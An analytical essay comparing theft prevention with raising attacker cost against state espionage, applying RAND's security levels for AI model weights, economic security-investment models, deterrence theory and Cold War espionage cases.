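# Raising the Attacker's Cost versus Preventing Theft: Two Goals of Security against State Espionage

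## Two security goals: stopping theft and making it costlier

Intelligence services steal secrets from foreign governments, companies and laboratories. The owners try to stop them mostly by familiar means, such as locks and guards, staff vetting, encryption, network monitoring, and rules about who may know what. These measures work fairly well against ordinary thieves, but a capable state is harder to stop. It can put a hundred people on one target for a year, intercept telephone and data lines, recruit the target's employees, and try again after a failure.

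Heavy spending has not reliably kept such opponents out. In a report on protecting AI models from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) listed US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among those that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice were not enough at the time to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

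A defender who believes this has to decide whether to keep strengthening its defenses until the state cannot get in, or to assume that the state probably will get in and spend the security budget on making the theft slower, more expensive and riskier, or on limiting how much is stolen.

The question has become pressing for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND cites reported production costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions, at a cost RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments such models process).

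### Prevention and attacker cost

Prevention means that a given attacker does not obtain the protected thing while it still matters. A vault that stops burglars has prevented burglary even if it would not stop an army, and a battle plan only needs to stay secret until the battle.

Attacker cost means the money, skilled staff, and time a theft requires, the tools it uses up, and the consequences of being caught. One such tool is a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Many break-ins rely on one. The flaw is valuable only while it stays unknown. If a victim notices the intrusion and works out how it happened, the software's maker can release a fix, and the attacker can no longer use the flaw against any target that installs the fix.

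The price of a tool is a poor guide to the cost of an attack because a state can reuse the tool. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state with a standing programme uses such a flaw many times, so each additional operation costs it much less than that. If it uses the flaw in twenty operations, the price works out to $25,000 per operation, unless one is detected early and the state can no longer use the flaw. A higher chance of detection may therefore hurt a state more than a higher price for the tool.

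### Four results short of prevention

Security measures can have results between full prevention and unhindered theft. One is displacement, in which the attacker moves to another route, target or time because the original one became harder. Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1971; thefts of new cars fell, and thefts of older cars rose. The locks therefore helped owners of new cars much more than they helped car owners as a whole. In espionage, the usual worry is that a service that cannot get through the network will turn to an insider, a person with legitimate access who steals or helps others steal. It may also mount a close-access operation, in which officers travel to the target's premises because remote entry has failed or is not enough.

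Safe-makers advertise how long their safes will delay a burglar. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates burglar-resistant safes in minutes, and a TL-30 label means that the door held out for thirty minutes of actual work with tools. That delay is useful if a guard will come by in time. Delaying the theft of a secret is useful if the thief is discovered or the secret becomes outdated in the meantime, and AI secrets become outdated quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's 2024 report, notes that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a thief delayed by sixteen months gets something that others can match with a quarter of the original computation.

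Security can also limit how much a successful theft takes. A shop that moves its takings from the till to a safe every hour may still be robbed, but the robber gets only an hour's takings. This works for things that are valuable in parts, which model weights mostly are not. One complete copy gives the thief everything, while a file missing most of its numbers is presumably close to useless. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, can be stolen in parts, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable one can leak in a short conversation. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge into compartments, so that an employee planted by a foreign service can reach only one area of it.

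Exposure is the chance that an operation is detected and its agents, tools or sponsor identified. In 2023 the Russian security firm Kaspersky discovered spyware on its own employees' iPhones, a case that RAND includes among its examples of successful attacks. But Kaspersky published what it found, Apple fixed the flaws, and the attackers lost a set of zero-days they could have used elsewhere.

One measure can produce several of these outcomes together. Suppose that a model's weights fill two terabytes, and that the only connection out of the storage system carries 100 megabytes a second. A thief who controls that connection can copy the weights in less than six hours. If the connection is capped at one megabyte a second, the theft takes about 23 days, during which somebody may notice the traffic and cut it off before the copy is finished. RAND records a heated debate among its experts about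 limiting the output of systems that hold weights. Some thought this an extremely useful control with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and severely disruptive.

### Odds and resources in RAND's five levels

Prevention sounds absolute, and attacker cost sounds like a fallback for those who have given up on it. RAND's scale for protecting model weights, which AI companies and their critics now use as a common reference, shows that the two are closer than that. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND ties each one to a class of attack that the defence should withstand, and describes the class by the resources behind a single operation. It calls these classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which come to this:

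| Level | Strength of the claim | Attacks it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | likely stops them | OC1: amateur attempts | one, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | likely stops most | OC2: professionals looking for an easy opening | one, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | likely stops them | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million |
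| SL4 | likely stops most | OC4: standard operations by leading state services | one hundred, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | could plausibly be said to stop most | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | one thousand, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion |

Besides money and headcount, the description covers attackers' infrastructure, their access to the target and the state powers they can use. An OC3 syndicate has its own attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target, whereas an OC3 insider has few resources but a great deal of access. OC4 attackers can also use state powers, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable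 states give the highest priority.

RAND does not promise at any level of its scale that the attacker will fail. Up to SL4 it says only that the defence is "likely" to hold, and above that its wording is weaker still. "Likely" also applies to a single operation, while a state can mount several. If a defence stops 95 per cent of attempts and an intelligence service makes twenty independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The true figure could be a good deal lower, because real attempts are not independent. An attacker who fails because the weights sit on an isolated network will probably fail for the same reason next time. A defender who wants to prevent theft by such a service therefore has an interest in how many attempts it can make, which depends on the attacker's cost.

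The attacker's costs also affect RAND's ratings directly. To build the scale, RAND asked experts how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be for each class of attacker. A method scored high only if the target had the weakness, the attacker could exploit it, and the attacker was willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. Repairing flaws addresses the first two conditions. A defence can reduce the attacker's willingness without repairing any flaws, if it makes discovery likely enough or embarrassing enough.

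Many measures on RAND's lists make more sense as ways to catch or slow an intruder than as barriers. SL3 calls for honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to reveal whoever touches them. For algorithmic insights at SL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add canary traps, which are false details planted in documents so that a leak reveals its source. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that a state will get through some of them.

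The two goals do differ in how the weakest route affects them. RAND warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for a gap elsewhere, since a forgotten second copy of the weights or one bribed engineer can be enough for a theft. Preventing theft requires closing every route, while the attacker's cost depends on the cheapest route still open. A company that spends millions on securing its network may therefore add very little to that cost if its staff are still easy to recruit. Participants in a May 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked recruitment and other human methods as their highest-priority concern.

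All of this is expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the attackers that matter here. The 32 people RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. But some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. If the pessimists are right, raising the attacker's cost fails against these top-priority operations, as does prevention.

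RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's later design study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, describes facilities built for that level, which would have to operate with limited connectivity and fixed software.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

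Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some force, because outsiders cannot see much of what separates one level from the next, such as how many people can read the weights, whether anyone reviews the logs, and how many layers are really independent. An assessor working from public statements and interviews could easily be wrong by half a level in either direction.

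*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026, describes which attackers the company says its weight security is meant to stop. They include cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard needed to stop those attackers. Anthropic's standard, ASL-3, does not quite match RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders as well as syndicates. Excluding sophisticated insiders might be enough to place a company just below SL3, whatever an inspection of its servers would show.

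The scope statement can also be read as a claim about the attacker's cost. If Anthropic's defences stop everything short of a novel zero-day chain, a state that wants the weights must use some of its scarcest tools or find a well-placed insider. That would raise the attacker's cost substantially but fall well short of preventing theft. Outsiders cannot tell how reliably the defences meet that standard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people for access to weights, and hourly renewal of privileged logins, but notes that its public version redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six.

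AI companies are closing the easier ways to extract a model's abilities by verifying customers more strictly and hindering distillation, which copies part of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its outputs. In the same report, Anthropic predicts that each route it closes will make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

### What would count as evidence

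Historical evidence on whether heavier security has ever had such effects on a state is easy to misread. Suppose a laboratory hardens its network in January, and by December its investigators have caught two employees passing files to a foreign service, after catching none the year before. This could be displacement from hacking to human agents, or it could just as easily be that the laboratory hired its first insider-threat team that spring and the employees had been passing files for years.

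So any such claim has to pass a test: what changed, compared with what counterfactual, and was security the cause?

It is hard to tell what a defensive improvement has changed because successful attacks are hidden. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Known attacks are more often the ones that went wrong for the attacker, and better monitoring uncovers more of them. If the number of detected intrusions rises after a defensive improvement, there may be more attacks, or the same number with fewer going unnoticed.

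The counterfactual is what the attacker would have taken, and when, without the security measure. Nobody observes it, so researchers need a substitute, such as the same attacker's behaviour before the measure or what happened to similar targets that never adopted it. The attacker's own files, showing the plans it dropped and its stated reasons, are the best evidence but are rarely available.

Even a real change against a fair comparison may have some other cause. An intelligence service may leave a target because its government lost interest, its budget shrank, or it already had what it came for. The British steering locks are good evidence of displacement because old and new cars were on the same streets in the same years, so a general rise or fall in car crime cannot explain why thefts of new cars fell while thefts of old cars rose. Studies of espionage seldom have such a good comparison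 group.

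## What formal models predict when an attack becomes more expensive

Nobody can observe what an attacker would have done without a security measure, but it is possible to work out what a calculating attacker should do. Take an intelligence service that weighs a single operation against a single target. It goes ahead if

pV − C − qL > 0

Here p is the chance of success, and V is the value of the prize to the service's government. C is the money, staff and tools the operation uses, q is the chance of exposure, and L is the loss that follows exposure, such as the arrest of an agent, the end of a useful zero-day, or sanctions. Attacker cost, in the broad sense, is C plus qL.

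Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and exposure would cost the service 100 (all sums are illustrative, in millions of dollars). The owner then hardens its network, which lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises C from 10 to 100 and q from 0.1 to 0.4.

| | Before hardening | After hardening | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (pV) | 500 | 200 | −300 |
| Cost of the operation (C) | 10 | 100 | −90 |
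| Expected loss from exposure (qL) | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Attacker's payoff | 480 | 60 | −420 |

The service still attacks because it expects a net gain of $60 million, even though the operation now costs ten times as much and is four times as likely to be exposed. Most of the drop in its payoff comes from the lower chance of success, p. The prize is so valuable that each percentage point of p is worth $10 million to the service, as much as the whole operation used to cost.

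However, raising the attacker's cost does make prevention easier, at least against an attacker who weighs expected gains against expected costs. The service breaks even when p equals (C + qL)/V, which was 2 per cent before the hardening and is 14 per cent after it. When attacks were cheap and quiet, the owner had to stop more than 98 per cent of attempts to deter the service. Now it has to stop a little more than 86 per cent.

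These results depend on V, which the defender does not know. A government that values the prize at $650 million would no longer find the hardened target worth attacking, but one that values it at $10 billion would still have an expected payoff of $1.86 billion, and the hardening would hardly matter. A model's production cost is some guide to how much a thief would save by stealing it, but a government that expects the model to determine the outcome of a military contest might value it at many times that amount.

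### Fewer operations

A positive payoff is a reason to attack only if the service can afford the operation. A service with $500 million and fifty targets like the one above can attack all fifty at $10 million each, and it should expect 25 successes. Once all fifty have hardened, the same budget pays for only five operations, with one expected success. Expected thefts fall by 96 per cent, but no target is safe, because any of the fifty could be among the five attacked. Expected exposures per theft also rise, from one for every five thefts to two for every theft.

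I think of this as the strongest result in favour of raising attacker cost, but it needs all the targets to harden.

If only one company hardens its systems, the service can still attack the other forty-nine for $490 million, which leaves it too little to attack the hardened one. That company benefits greatly, and the others gain almost nothing.

The company with the most valuable assets may see no relief either way, because a service that can mount only five operations will choose the five most valuable targets. Spending could also exceed $500 million. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than a hundred standard operations a year at up to $10 million each, which allows for spending of about $1 billion, and a government can approve more money for a target it badly wants. It cannot train experienced operators as quickly, so a measure that ties up skilled people for months probably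 limits a leading service more than one that only raises its spending.

### A second way in

Suppose the service can also recruit an agent inside the company. The agent costs $20 million to recruit and run, with a 40 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of an exposure that would cost the service $200 million. The expected payoff is 400 − 20 − 80, or $300 million.

Before the hardening, the service prefers the network, which is worth 480 to it. Hardening reduces that to 60, so the service turns to the agent, which is worth 300. The attacker's payoff has fallen from 480 to 300, and further work on the network cannot reduce it below 300. Work on the insider route alone would have achieved nothing, because the service would have kept using the network. If the company reduces both routes to 60, the attacker's payoff falls to 60.

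The owner also gains less than the attacker loses. The spy service's payoff falls by more than a third when it has to change route, but the chance that the company loses its secret falls only from 50 per cent to 40.

These calculations assume that the service picks one route. If it can use both at once, and each succeeds or fails independently, it would have done so before the hardening, for a payoff of 580 and a 70 per cent chance of success. After the hardening, the network attempt would no longer be worth its cost, so the service would rely on the agent alone and the chance of theft would fall to 40 per cent. How much displacement weakens a defensive measure therefore depends a good deal on whether the attacker was already using the other route.

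Real targets have more than two ways in. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye lists networks, supply chains and human insiders, and points out that disconnecting a system from the internet does not stop attacks through supply chains or insiders. The Stuxnet virus, for example, destroyed Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection.

### Delay

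For a secret that loses its value with age, the owner needs to know how long it is likely to last. Let p now stand for the chance of theft in any one year. The chance of a theft within t years is then

1 − (1 − p)^t

If security lowers the yearly chance of theft from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the chance of a theft within two years falls from 75 per cent to 19 per cent, but the chance within ten years is still 65 per cent. The improvement is therefore worth most for secrets with a short life. On the trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report for language models, others can reach the same performance after two years with an eighth of the computing power.

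The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that a failure in the first year does not affect the second. Both assumptions are doubtful. Suppose the 0.1 is the chance that the company has overlooked a hole, which the service would find within a year, and that the service cannot succeed without one. Its chance of success over two years is then still 10 per cent, because a company that survives the first year has no hole to find. Learning, by contrast, raises the chance over time. If the service spends its first year mapping the network and befriending staff, and its chance in the second year rises to 0.3, the two-year figure is 37 per cent. A patient state programme is probably closer to the second case.

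### How much a firm should spend

The attack condition gives no answer to how much a defender should spend. The best-known model for that question comes from two accounting professors at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that decides once how much to spend on protecting one set of information. An attack would succeed with probability v if the firm did nothing more. If it spends z, the probability falls to S(z, v), and the firm's net benefit is

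[v − S(z, v)] × potential loss − z

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm's potential loss is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. They assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum brings that chance to zero. The firm should stop spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

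They study two families of formulas for S. One is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is. With β = 1, α = 0.00001, a potential loss of $400,000 and a v of one half, the firm expects to lose $200,000 if it spends nothing. Its best spending is $41,421, about 21 per cent of that expected loss. This lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 50 per cent to about 35 per cent, and any further spending would cost more than it saved. For both families, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. A firm may therefore spend the best amount under the model and still be quite likely to suffer a breach.

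In the other family, S = v^(αz+1), information that is already very exposed is also very expensive to protect. With the same α and potential loss, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. Gordon and Loeb's example of the upper range is a firm's plan to sell a business unit, which so many people know about that monitoring them all would cost too much. An algorithmic insight that half the research staff can explain may also be too expensive to protect.

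The 37 per cent figure is a poor guide for anyone defending against a state. Gordon and Loeb write that they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. The firm in their model is risk-neutral, so it treats a small chance of ruin like any other expected cost, and they accept that a risk-averse firm would spend more. They also leave out fixed costs, which are high for an isolated data centre. Even for ordinary firms, the ceiling depends on the choice of formula. Relaxing one of the model's conditions can raise the optimal spending to as much as 100 per cent of the expected loss.

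The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, which is a more serious problem for studying attacker cost. The firm can make an attack less likely to succeed, but it cannot discourage the attacker or divert it to another target. Gordon and Loeb mention an exception in a footnote. If every employee with access counts as a threat, the firm can reduce the threat by giving fewer people access.

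*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a strategic attacker. The defender's best spending is then generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure, and it jumps at certain levels of initial vulnerability instead of changing smoothly. The attack condition may explain the jumps. Near the attacker's break-even point, a little more security can turn its payoff negative and remove the threat altogether, so the last dollars may be worth more than the first. A company could aim for that point if it knew a foreign government's V. Otherwise, it could stop just short and get much less for its money, or spend far more than it needs to.

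### Repairing the cheapest route

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's iterated weakest link model describes an attacker who switches between routes of attack. The defender knows only roughly what each route would cost the attacker, who knows the costs exactly. In each round the defender chooses which routes to close, and the attacker takes the cheapest one still open if it is profitable.

Suppose there are four routes, which cost the attacker 10, 20, 40 and 80, and a successful attack brings in 50. A defender who knew this would close only the first three. A defender who does not know the order can guess which routes to close, or can wait for an attack, repair the route it used, and wait again. If the defender waits, the attacker gives up after three attacks and three repairs. The defender has then suffered three losses but spent nothing on the fourth route, which the attacker would not have used.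 Böhme and Moore show that such waiting, which looks like negligence, can be rational when the defender is uncertain enough about where the attacks will come.

In Britain, for example, when chips made cloned payment cards useless in shops and cash machines, criminals took the clones to foreign cash machines and turned to purchases that didn't require the physical card. Many banks responded with PIN readers for online payments.

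*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to the period before software goes into use. Secure engineering at that stage reduces the defender's uncertainty about its own flaws and raises the attacker's costs. Both effects weaken the case for waiting, because a defender that knows its weak points learns less from an attack.

A bank can wait because it learns of fraud from its customers and survives each loss. The victim of successful spying often never learns of it, and so doesn't know which route to repair. With model weights there may be no second round, since one complete copy is enough. The attacker will also spend much more before giving up. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 50, all four routes are profitable, and closing the first three only raises the cost of an attack from 10 to 80.

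### Deterrence by denial

NATO faced a version of this problem in the Cold War, when it had to decide whether strong armies in Europe would discourage a Soviet invasion or whether only the threat of nuclear retaliation would. The American theorist Glenn Snyder called the first approach deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. As Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces what the enemy is able to do. A vault deters a burglar who sees it and goes home, and it defends against one who tries to open it and fails.

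A vault can both stop thieves and discourage them from trying. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) makes the same point about military denial, which helps to fend off an attack and can also influence the enemy's calculation beforehand. Money spent on denial is therefore still useful if deterrence fails. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, criticizes current writing on denial for conflating two traditions, coercion and control. The confusion matters for security budgets too, because evidence that a measure stops intruders doesn't show that it discourages them.

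Snyder thought denial was the more credible threat, because a defender will almost certainly defend itself but may hesitate to retaliate. Denial also does the aggressor less damage, and the aggressor can estimate that damage more easily. The first two points apply well to espionage. A company's access controls work without any political decision, and an intelligence service that fails to get past them may lose only a few months' work. The third point applies poorly, because an army is hard to hide, whereas companies keep much of their monitoring secret for good reason. A defense that spies do not know about, such as a hidden decoy server, can catch them but cannot deter them.

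Yamashita also gives a formula by the political scientist Alexander George, under which deterrence is likely to succeed if p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the probability of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage it expects to suffer, and B its benefit. Under this formula, the aggressor either suffers retaliation or enjoys the benefit, which is a reasonable simplification for an invasion but not for a theft. A spy service pays for its operation whether or not anyone notices, and it can keep the stolen files even if it loses its agent. The attack condition therefore has separate terms for success and exposure.

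Nye recounts that early writers on deterrence in cyberspace turned to denial because a victim who cannot identify an attacker cannot easily punish it. He argues that nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention, while much of what happens on networks is more like crime, which governments deter imperfectly and still think worth deterring. A defence that uses up attackers' limited time and resources can make some attacks not worth the trouble. But Nye does not expect this to stop advanced persistent threats, the patient and well-funded intruders who mostly work for states. He writes that a major military or intelligence agency is likely to get through most defences with time and effort, though he thinks effective defence combined with a threat of punishment can affect even such an agency's calculations.

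The worked example supports him on the combination. Before the hardening, the loss from exposure would have had to exceed $4.9 billion to make the attack not worthwhile, because the service had only a 10 per cent chance of being exposed. After the hardening, any loss above $250 million is enough. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that governments have relied too much on denial and should hold states accountable for their actions in cyberspace, using means such as sanctions and indictments. On these numbers, such penalties would do quite a lot to deter attacks on a hard target but very little if the target is easy.

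Some penalties work even if the victim doesn't know who attacked. Nye's example is publishing the attacker's code, which can deprive the attacker of its zero-days, much as Kaspersky's publication did. The effect of other penalties depends heavily on the state. China has more to lose from economic disruption than North Korea, which trades little with the rest of the world. Nye also warns against treating a state as a single decision-maker, since Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may see the same risk quite differently. If the officers who run an operation get the credit for a success and the diplomats deal with the scandal, the L that affects the decision could be much smaller than the loss to the country.

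Theorists have not settled how well denial works in practice. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* places imposing costs between denial and punishment, and says that scholars know less about when denial succeeds than about when punishment does. A reviewer of *Deterrence by Denial*, a 2021 essay collection, traces this neglect to the Cold War, when theorists concentrated on punishment by nuclear weapons.

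## What opened Cold War archives show

Applying the attack condition requires information that normally only the spy service has, such as what it expected to gain and which routes it considered. A few Cold War operations are better documented than modern ones because East Germany collapsed and left many of its files behind, a KGB officer copied parts of the KGB's archive, and Western governments obtained Soviet planning papers while the Soviet Union still existed.

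### Secrecy at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, seems to have seen secrecy as a way to raise the attacker's cost. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) explains to a reader that generals like Groves would not have expected secrecy to stop other countries from ever getting the bomb. They wanted those countries to need more time and resources to build one, and thought the expense might deter some of them.

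The Army put the bomb's designers behind a fence at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Its security officers vetted staff, read their mail and listened to their telephone calls. Across the wider project, Groves divided the work into compartments so that most people knew only their own part. These measures caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. Investigators later identified three: Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British delegation; David Greenglass, a machinist; and Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he decided to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. At least one other spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. His role stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

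Soviet intelligence normally worked by recruiting agents, so the record gives little support to the idea that tight security closed other routes and left only insiders. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, the historian John Earl Haynes describes Soviet spying in the United States as episodic in the 1920s, when there was no embassy to work from, and says that this changed in the 1930s, after the two countries established diplomatic relations. The former KGB officer Vassiliev's notes from the KGB's file on the atomic project, code-named "Enormous", appear in *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*. They open with a cable of November 1941, ten months before Groves took charge of the project. Security also had no remote route to close, because nobody in 1943 could copy a blueprint over a telephone line.

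The evidence that security affected where the agents were is somewhat better. In November 1944 Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, reported that many American organisations and scientists were working on the bomb but that their cultivation "develops poorly". Most of his information about the American project came through the service's station in London. Spartacus Educational's *Pavel Fitin* reproduces the passage. Britain was a partner in the project and did its own vetting, so a secret the Americans guarded well could still leak through the British.

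That could be displacement to a less careful ally, but the Soviet service already had excellent sources in London before the Manhattan Project existed. Poor work by Soviet officers may also explain the poor results in America. Headquarters was ready to blame them. An internal Soviet report of December 1949, published by History News Network (2005), includes a complaint that a field station had not carried out its instructions on acquiring agents. Recruitment also mattered less than it might have, because some of the best sources volunteered. Hall did so in the same autumn that Fitin was complaining.

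The surveillance did make spying harder in one way. Security officers watched both the bomb scientists and the Soviet diplomats, so a direct meeting would have been conspicuous. The Soviet service therefore put a courier, Harry Gold, between them. That gave the FBI one more person to catch, and when it caught Gold, he told it everything. But Gold's testimony was useless against Hall, who had used a different courier. Prosecutors never charged Hall, although by the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done.

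The Soviet Union lost its agents to exposure only after they had passed on the bomb's design. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Fuchs did not confess until January 1950.

The historian David Holloway believes the stolen secrets cut months or even years off the Soviet atomic programme, Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that espionage had supplied "very important guidelines for our research". Wellerstein thinks the time saved is difficult to quantify, because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the material and redid all of the work themselves.

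American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb are an uncertain guide to how much time espionage saved. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes an estimate that the Soviet Union would need five years from 1946, or until about 1951. The bomb came two years sooner, which happens to match the usual estimate of the time spies saved. But the forecasters could have been wrong about Soviet industry or uranium as well as about espionage, and they disagreed widely. The physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that the bomb would take at least until 1952 and that he would not be surprised by 1970.

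Even a firm figure of two years would measure only the delay that perfect security could have added. Judging how much the actual security raised the attacker's cost requires the delay it added, which is the difference between 1949 and the date at which the Soviet Union would have had a bomb if Groves had guarded nothing. None of these estimates measures that.

Security may also have reduced how much the spies stole. They gave the Soviet Union a reasonably complete account of implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. Most of the labour in making a bomb, however, goes into producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, and Wellerstein writes that Soviet scientists had some stolen information on those processes but had to do most of the work themselves. This is roughly what one would expect if compartments worked, because Groves enforced them less strictly among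 the scientists at Los Alamos than in the factories. One would also expect it if compartments had no effect, because a design fits on a few sheets of paper, while the knowledge of how to run an enrichment plant is spread over thousands of people and is hard to write down.

### The Stasi after the Berlin Wall

In the second case, the spy service's own government created the obstacle. In the 1950s, the Stasi, the East German security ministry, hid its agents among the large numbers of people moving to West Germany. Then East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August 1961 to stop its citizens leaving. Migration could no longer provide the same cover, and anyone who did cross the inner German border faced closer scrutiny. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) write in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* that the Stasi then relied more on recruiting new informants inside West Germany, particularly at universities.

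The Berlin Wall provides better evidence about cause than the Manhattan Project. East Germany did not build the Wall to affect its own espionage, and the West did not build it in response to a wave of spying, so its timing did not depend on the Stasi's interest in its targets. A rival explanation is that industry was becoming more technical, and a service that wanted electronics and aircraft secrets would have needed people with engineering degrees whether or not the border was open. Most of the Stasi's informants in the West were engineers or salaried employees with science degrees, often in the middle ranks. Dieter Feuerstein, for example, passed on top-secret military plans while working as an engineer at the aerospace company MBB.

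The change of route probably caused some delay, because students had no secrets to give and the Stasi would have had to wait for them to graduate, find the right job and be trusted in it. Planted migrants also had to find jobs, though, and Glitz and Meyersson give no figures for how long either took. Recruiting students also carried a different risk, since a West German student might report an officer's approach to the police. An agent sent from the East had already agreed to spy, but the police might want to check the agent's past.

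The new route eventually proved productive. The surviving database of the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, and Glitz and Meyersson find that this material narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany. The database does not cover the years before 1961, so researchers cannot use it to compare how much the Stasi collected before and after the Wall was built. There is reasonable evidence that spying shifted to the new route, but the size of any delay or loss is unknown.

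### Buying around the embargo

For 45 years the United States and its allies restricted what their companies could sell to the communist world. They coordinated the lists of forbidden goods through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in January 1950. An embargo differs from a security programme because it restrains sellers who would often like to make the sale, while a laboratory's guards protect something its owner wants to keep. But the embargo closed an easy route to goods that a capable state wanted, and that state's response is unusually well documented.

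According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology allocated scarce hard currency to legal purchases. If the committee could not get a technology openly or legally, it tasked Soviet intelligence with acquiring it secretly.

Silicon is the clearest example. Before 1980, the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, mostly from the United States, West Germany and Japan, and no export control prevented it. After Western governments restricted sales, Soviet buyers kept acquiring silicon through worldwide smuggling. This account comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which draws on Soviet reports that Western governments had obtained. It doesn't give the tonnage or price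 after 1980, so the restrictions' effect on supply is unclear.

CoCom allowed more legal sales of embargoed goods in the same decade in which Soviet buyers were smuggling in chip-making machinery. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, records that CoCom approved $11 million worth of exceptions to its lists in 1967 and $214 million worth in 1977. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets collected each year were unclassified. But of the items that Soviet industry valued most, Western governments restricted about three quarters, and the Soviet intelligence services and their East European partners helped collect about 90 per cent. So the spies seem to have done most of their important work collecting restricted items.

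Smuggling cost more than legal purchase, but the premium was modest. Gerhardt Ronneberger, an East German trade official who bought embargoed electronics for the Stasi, paid 30 to 80 per cent above the going rate. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes the fees of the Soviet Union's hired smugglers as "lucrative, but not outrageous". A premium of that size would not deter a government that expected a purchase to save it years of research, but it used up hard currency, which was scarce throughout the communist bloc. Macrakis (2008) recounts in *The Computer Fiasco* that when police detained Ronneberger's Stasi superior, Artur Wenzel, in December 1989, they seized suitcases holding more than half a million West German marks.

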